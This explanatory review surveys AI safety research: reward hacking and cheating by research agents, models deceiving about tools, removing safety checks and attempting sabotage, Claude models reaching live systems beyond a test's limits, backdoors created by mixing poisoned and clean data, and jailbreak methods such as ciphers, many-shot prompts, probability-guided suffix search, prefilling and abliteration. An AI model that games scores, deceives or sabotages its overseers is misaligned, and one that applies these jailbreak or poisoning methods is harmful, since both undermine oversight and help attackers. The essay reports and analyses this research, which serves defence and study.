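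Number lists like this can pass on a trait only if both models started from the same weights, so lists written by Qwen probably would not have this effect on GPT or Claude. But the strengthening effect of clean data is more general. Clarke and colleagues also saw it with text from a book of old bird names and with a small image classifier.

In one safety experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on examples in which an assistant games the stated grading criterion, all under a system prompt that asked it to get past the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt was 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to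 only 4.5% of questions under the normal prompt, so a routine test would have found nothing unusual.

A simple regression model offers an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, and training finds it easier to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the model predicts that the student will show a fraction

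$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

of the trait when the trigger is present. The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, while $a$ and $c$ are constants for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a fraction of only 0.03 by themselves. With 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples added, the fraction is 0.76.

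The formula doesn't cover every case, since 50,000 or more poisoned examples taught a small Gemma model the German habit without any clean data. But the experiments show a weakness in checking training data one batch at a time, because a batch that has no effect alone may create a backdoor when a developer combines it with others. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify each batch's source, but they haven't tested this, nor have they tested full fine-tuning of larger models.

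### Automated safety research on small models

Small models are convenient for safety research because an experiment can finish in minutes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this speed to let AI agents do the research. The project, carried out with Anthropic, covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty. The targets were five open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

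For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the target's general abilities. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

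$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left one benchmark unchanged scored zero even if it did well on the others.

The top method for each failure also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. To counter jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction, a technique already well known for removing safeguards.

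Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the conditions favored the agents. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and read it as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

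The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a harder problem, that automated research could contain systematic errors which neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, so their success is weak evidence about research without such benchmarks.

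*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents the task of finding ways to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. The task was a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The weak and strong models were Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using weak labels. Nine agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

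### Model size and tests on production models

The main objection to all this work is that a result from a small model may not hold for the far larger systems that companies sell. With insecure code, larger models were more prone to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds, while three others did so with only one. Researchers who tested only small models might have concluded that training on insecure code posed no danger.

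Turner and colleagues used different training data, which may explain the apparent inconsistency between this result and their tiny model organisms. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and others in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Factors other than size also matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that two of the newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible.

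Developers of closed models have also seen models that learned one kind of cheating misbehave in other ways. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive about tools it couldn't use and more willing to remove safety checks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans of Truthful AI describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, became broadly misaligned and attempted sabotage when the company ran it in a real codebase.

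The table sets results on open models beside the corresponding tests on production models.

| Finding or method | Open models | Production model |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from insecure code | Consistent in 2 of 12 | GPT-4o: deception rose by 23.1 percentage points |
| A 19th-century persona from old bird names | Much weaker than in GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1: broad change of persona |
| Steering with persona features | Up to 62% misaligned | GPT-4o: caused and suppressed misalignment |
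| Gentler fine-tuning | Early stopping avoided the problem in 5 of 7 affected runs | GPT-4o: a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of misalignment |
| Agents' method for correcting weak labels | Recovered 78% of lost performance | Claude Sonnet 4: gained 0.5 points, within the noise |
| Agents' search for safety training | Improved all ten failures | Early Claude Opus 4.8: reached 65%, against 72% for the released model |

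Emergent misalignment occurs in production models, since researchers first found it in one. There is much weaker evidence that safety methods developed on small models work in production models. Wen and colleagues' label correction is the only method in the table that agents developed on small models and researchers then tried on a production system. It made no measurable difference there. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between answers, which were too weak in Anthropic's data to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that eliciting these preferences better would help, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

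The Opus result is more encouraging, but it doesn't test transfer from small models, because Claude Sonnet 5 ran its search for training data on the Opus checkpoint itself, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-related training, and the 65% comes from the same type of audit that the search optimized for. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, so repeating the training takes little compute. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

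## Jailbreaks found without access to weights

People have found many serious jailbreaks using only a chat window or an ordinary API account. The more of closed models' weaknesses people can find this way, the less credit open weights deserve for finding them.

### Where 28 jailbreaks came from

In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks to test whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable. Their catalogue gives the origin of each one, which provides a rough count of jailbreaks by origin.

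| Origin | Jailbreaks | Of which ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks | 15 | 11 |
| Expert red-teaming organisations | 5 | 3 |
| Academic papers on jailbreaks | 6 | 5 |
| A 2026 paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 1 | 0 |
| An independent jailbreaker known as Pliny | 1 | 0 |

The ciphers encode a request so that safeguards do not recognise it. The other jailbreaks use methods such as role-play and prompt injection. Only GCG, one of the six from academic papers, needs gradients.

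Anthropic's collection shows that outsiders can produce a large and varied set of attacks on a closed system without access to its gradients. The share that needed no weights, 27 of 28, can't be generalized to all jailbreaks, because Anthropic chose the collection and drew heavily on its own bounty, whose participants had no access to Claude's weights. Some participants also used other language models to develop their attacks, and those may have included open ones.

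Zhu and colleagues tried these attacks with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models guarded by Anthropic's classifiers, and most almost never got through. The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that automatically searches for text that makes a classifier miss a harmful request. It evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and lowered the models' scores on harmless science questions by less than 5%. One complex cipher from the bounty evaded them 52% to 92% of the time, but it reduced the models' ability by about a third.

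The search needs only black-box access, so it can be run without the weights of Claude or the classifier. However, Anthropic ran it on its own system. An outsider would have to make the attempts through an account, and Anthropic could notice that the account kept triggering its classifiers.

### Anthropic's bug bounty and public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard that most of this testing targeted. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and the company trains classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another scored Claude's answer as it appeared, so the software could stop the answer partway through.

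To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report and told participants how the system was built. About 183 people actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the task, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000 hours", which reflects the low end of that range.

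Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's, though nine contained more than six such answers. Anthropic still paid out $95,000. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for a product.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained answers so long that they matched the grader's checklist through length alone. One report looked like a universal jailbreak but relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was in the surrounding service, so studying the model's weights would not have revealed it.

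In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a version with fewer false alarms to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

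The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, while someone following a weapon recipe would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on its commercial service it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because one that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with the most successful bounty participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of $N$ independent steps, the chance of getting all of them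 is $0.6^N$, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 22% for three. A partial jailbreak could therefore matter a great deal to someone who already knows most of the process.

### How the findings changed the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing found in the first design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a computer program, and have Claude reassemble them. They could also have Claude answer in a code or metaphor that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier was not given.

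Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This raised the compute needed for classification by about half, which the company then reduced by first screening conversations with classifiers and probes that use less compute. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities in each design, meaning attacks that got detailed enough answers to more than five of eight questions.

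| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The counts are small. If the final design had been no better than the first, red-teamers would have been expected to find $\lambda = 3.7$ vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. On a simple model of independent attempts, the chance of finding one or none would then be

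$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx 0.12$$

so that row could be luck. The three newer designs together are more convincing, with 8 vulnerabilities where the old rate would predict about 19. The questions and prizes changed between rounds, though, and attempts by the same person aren't really independent.

Anthropic has published both the weaknesses and the change it made in response, which is unusual, and nobody needed downloadable weights at any stage. It continued the bounty arrangement in May 2025, when it moved participants to an invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums.

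### Many-shot jailbreaking

Researchers inside closed laboratories also find jailbreaks. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, which describes a jailbreak that exploits the amount of text a model can read at once. The researchers filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added a real harmful question at the end. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently.

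A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and the attack seems to use this ability. Its effect grows according to a power law. With $n$ examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose that $C$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. Four examples give a value of 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, and 256 examples give 0.625, or about 54%.

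Safety fine-tuning raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, even when the training included many-shot attacks. If training doubles $C$ in this example, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to get the same result. An attacker can therefore offset the fine-tuning with a longer prompt. Larger models generally needed fewer examples, probably because they learn better from a prompt.

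Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all of them give malevolent answers to a personality questionnaire. The open models helped show that the problem was general, but Anthropic could have discovered it without them. To write the harmful examples, Anthropic used an internal model that had not been trained to refuse, although Anil and colleagues note that an open model of the same kind would also work.

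The best defence tested in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) added warnings to the prompt before it reached the model. In a test with 205 examples, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas adding examples of refusals only cut it to 54%. Anthropic had not yet measured how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use. *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that the company briefed other developers before publication and put some mitigations in place, but does not specify whether these included the warnings.

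Open weights were more useful after many-shot jailbreaking had been discovered. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the attack's power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) finds that each added example moves the model's internal representation of the final request further from the region associated with refusal. Its defence, SafeEnd, substantially reduced the attack's success on both open-weight and closed models.

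### Attacks that used token probabilities

Some attacks need the model's token probabilities as well as its text, but not its weights. OpenAI's API can return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Andriushchenko and colleagues used these to guide a random search, which, unlike GCG, needs no gradients. They changed part of a suffix at random and kept the change if it made an agreeable first word more likely.

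The researchers first wrote a prompt template by trial and error on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, where it worked on all 50 of their requests without any search. The table gives results for some stronger models. The researchers allowed several attempts per request, so the rates measure how many requests had at least one successful attempt, not how often a single attempt succeeds.

| Closed model | What the attack used | Success rate |
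|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Template only | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Template and token probabilities | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Customised template only | 72% |
| GPT-4o | Customised template and token probabilities | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Template and a suffix built on GPT-4 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Template and a suffix built on GPT-4 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Template and a prefilled answer | 100% |

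Anthropic did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers could not run the search on Claude. Instead, they either transferred suffixes from GPT-4, with a closed model as the surrogate, or used the prefilling option that Anthropic then offered.

A closed developer can withdraw features like these, and researchers then lose them too. Two earlier attacks relied on an OpenAI setting that let customers alter token probabilities, and both stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting's behavior. Andriushchenko and colleagues relied partly on free credits from OpenAI and free access from Anthropic, so their study depended on the companies' goodwill as well as on what the APIs exposed.

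### The case for deeper access under supervision

Closed developers could give researchers more than an API without publishing any weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that audits need this additional access. An auditor who can only prompt a model can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out with any finite number of prompts.

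One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor could find no difference between the model's answers to conservatives and its answers to liberals, but other questions might still produce one. Showing that the model's activations carry no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers to them.

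Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient, citing GCG's success against GPT-4 and Claude 2. This claim now has weaker support for language models, since Nasr and colleagues later had more success with other kinds of search. The argument about diagnosis doesn't depend on which attack is strongest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, since black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the actual system behaves.

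Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent leaks. Auditors could send their code to the developer's servers, which would run it on the model and return the results. They could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at reactors. Or contracts and professional rules could bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing.

The remote option is difficult because some results reveal the weights. If a weight matrix $W$ has 5,000 columns, for example, an auditor can calculate all its entries from 5,000 linearly independent input activations $h$ and the corresponding products $Wh$. The developer would therefore have to restrict some requests, and Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes about them.

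### Safe harbours and the choice of researchers

Researchers who only send prompts can still risk legal action or account suspension. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that the rules against misuse also forbid much honest testing, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They propose a legal safe harbour, which would commit companies not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. They also propose a technical safe harbour, which would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension.

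The second protection requires somebody to decide who counts as a researcher. If the company decides, it has a conflict of interest, because it can favour people it knows or agrees with. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes, and that applicants without connections might hear nothing. This impression comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. They suggest that companies let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, or at least give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

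Safe harbours would make black-box testing safer for researchers but would not give them access to gradients or activations. Supervised access would allow deeper testing, but only by a chosen few. Researchers can study a downloaded model without needing approval or risking the suspension of an account.

### What supervised access has produced

The best-known arrangements are with governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to its systems at several stages of development. OpenAI has similar voluntary agreements. CyberScoop reported that the government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, both companies made security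 improvements as a result.

Anthropic's partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration led to a classifier for requests about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic has deployed on conversations with Claude. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. FAR.AI also warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

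Developers can search their own systems for attacks without outside help. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections that work against its Atlas browser agent. In December 2025, it released a security update after internal testing uncovered a new class of attack, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

Deeper access has also caused accidents, because testers sometimes need a powerful model without its safeguards. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained access to real computer systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment, run by another organisation and still connected to the internet. A few days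 later, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's plans in response cover monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents.

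## Misuse of modified open models and the 2026 dispute over releasing weights

Outside testers need a developer's cooperation to study a closed model without its safeguards. With open-weight models, anyone can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed, or pay a company to run one. These modified models are easy to count, but the harm people have done with them is much harder to establish.

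### Stripped models on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tags include "uncensored" and "abliterated", the word for models edited to suppress the refusal direction. In May, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the site had over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they now outnumbered models whose safeguards had been removed by other methods.

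These figures count uploads, and one popular model can account for many of them because people post separate versions compressed for different hardware. The figures also do not measure danger. Removing a small model's refusals does not add to its knowledge, which is why the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured was wider for larger models.

The uploaders' descriptions are more specific, though they are also advertising. Stokel-Walker found an edited version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August 2026. The edited version's maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The makers of another version say it has produced working ransomware.

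Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model edited to remove refusals may not be designed for any particular purpose. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber work. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told him that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research led to the technique, said he felt "a bit torn". Determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but a public site also gives edited models to people who lack the skill or wouldn't take the trouble.

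### Selling models that don't refuse

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells access to edited models. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 and said, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that it would do the "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work other models refuse". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, had announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Abliteration's version therefore appeared within days of the weights.

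The edited model still refuses to produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Customers reach it through a web page or an API, so Abliteration could in principle watch for misuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. SC Media reports that customers can also add a moderation layer with their own rules. A company founder told the outlet that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm.

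Other sellers advertise to criminals directly. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an "uncensored" AI service advertised underground, and warns that such services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. But an "uncensored" service isn't necessarily built on a modified open model. Kriminal, another criminal service, resold a jailbroken version of Grok, a closed model from xAI.

### Which models criminals have used

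The clearest harm from modified open models involves images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, reported finding nearly 3,000 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum that broke British law. Offenders were using openly released image generators, which they could fine-tune on pictures of real victims and run on their own computers, where no company could filter the results. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos, up from 13 the year before, though the count doesn't show which generators made them.

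This harm depended directly on downloadable weights, but it came from image generators, and most of the safety research on refusals and jailbreaks used language models. It is therefore strong evidence about how companies should release image generators, but weaker evidence about how they should release language models such as Llama or Qwen.

The best-documented cyberattacks used closed models:

| Case | Model or tool | Weights | What investigators recorded |
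|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage linked to Russia | Claude | Closed | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Claude | Closed | Over a terabyte of data stolen from one technology provider |
| Attackers' prompt logs | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini | Mainly cloud services | Malware, criminal campaigns and searches for software flaws |
| Kriminal | Grok | Closed | Resale of jailbroken access |
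| Abuse imagery | Altered image generators | Open | Nearly 3,000 illegal images on one forum |

The first two cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite and retest it if they did. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Closing accounts is less effective against attackers like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who took AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

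Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful tasks. Attackers may also have had little chance to try, since Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview.

The prompt logs in the third row come from Talos, Cisco's threat research group. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses records that attackers left on machines running cloud-based AI tools. Most of the attackers needed no sophisticated jailbreak. They told the model that they had permission, and it complied. In one case, a model built tools for flooding websites with traffic before it objected to what the operator was doing. Another attacker ran into a refusal and switched to an uncensored model, which finished the task.

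That last case is direct evidence that a model without safeguards helped someone get past a refusal, but it is only one case. The logs don't measure how common such cases are, because Talos collected them from cloud tools. Anthropic likewise sees only what people do with Claude. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no AI company receives the prompts or has an account to close. Suppose investigators can see one in five attacks that use cloud services and one in a hundred that use private copies. The record would then contain twenty cloud cases for every private one, even if the two kinds of attack were equally common.

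### What marginal risk measures

Even a complete record of attacks using open models would overstate the harm from releasing them, because some of the attackers would otherwise have used something else. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what closed models, earlier open models and ordinary tools already allow:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

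Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies in a year if a new open model is not released, and 115 if it is, using the model in 80 of those cases. The marginal harm is 15 break-ins, because most of those 80 attacks would have happened anyway. If defenders use the model to fix flaws and this prevents 20 of the 115 break-ins, the total falls to 95 and the release has reduced harm.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, built its report on open-weight models around this comparison. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and be ready to act.

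Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the marginal risk in cybersecurity is low because a skilled, well-funded team could already break into almost any organisation without AI. Defenders also outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can test their software before they release it. Saxe adds that attackers have been able to use AI to write deceptive messages for several years, but this has not transformed their operations.

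The point about skilled teams is probably right, but the greater worry is people who could not have carried out such attacks before. The evidence on them is mixed. Anthropic describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Talos found that novices could make malicious tools that technically worked, but that the tools did little and the novices could hardly improve them. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, which could explain much of the difference between the two accounts.

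Saxe also expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, where companies can watch them. The cases from Anthropic and Talos show that many attackers have used closed models anyway. The marginal risk of open models looks lower for now because closed ones have worked well enough for criminals. If companies get better at stopping misuse, more criminals will have a reason to switch to open models, and the marginal risk will rise even if those models stay the same.

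### How far open models trail

The comparison also depends on timing. If a closed model can already do something dangerous, an open model with the same ability adds less risk, but it still gives that ability to people whom the closed model's safeguards would have stopped. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones in cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

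The institute ran two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The attack on the main network has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed models | Delay |
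|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The institute's overall estimate is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best of its time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, supports the lower end of the range. It also judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months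 before GLM-5.2.

A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, while the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $46 and $1.19. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and it treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Finally, it warns that the result does not predict how soon an open model will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

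The institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used the gap this way when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, having trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of building exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws.

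*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate test after the researchers removed its restrictions. Anthropic concludes that the weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors".

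The comparison with Claude describes what an attacker faces in practice. It doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is better, because Anthropic's classifiers may have stopped some of the attacks.

GLM-5.3 also wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Someone running a private copy can keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one working exploit about 72% of the time. But some flaws are harder to exploit than others, and extra attempts on those would help less. An exploit for a known flaw works only against people who have not installed the fix.

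Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited the page in Firefox.

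These are all controlled tests. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, wrote in early autumn that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He added that the world would probably have been fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, which people called Black October, followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox page, for instance, does nothing until a victim visits it.

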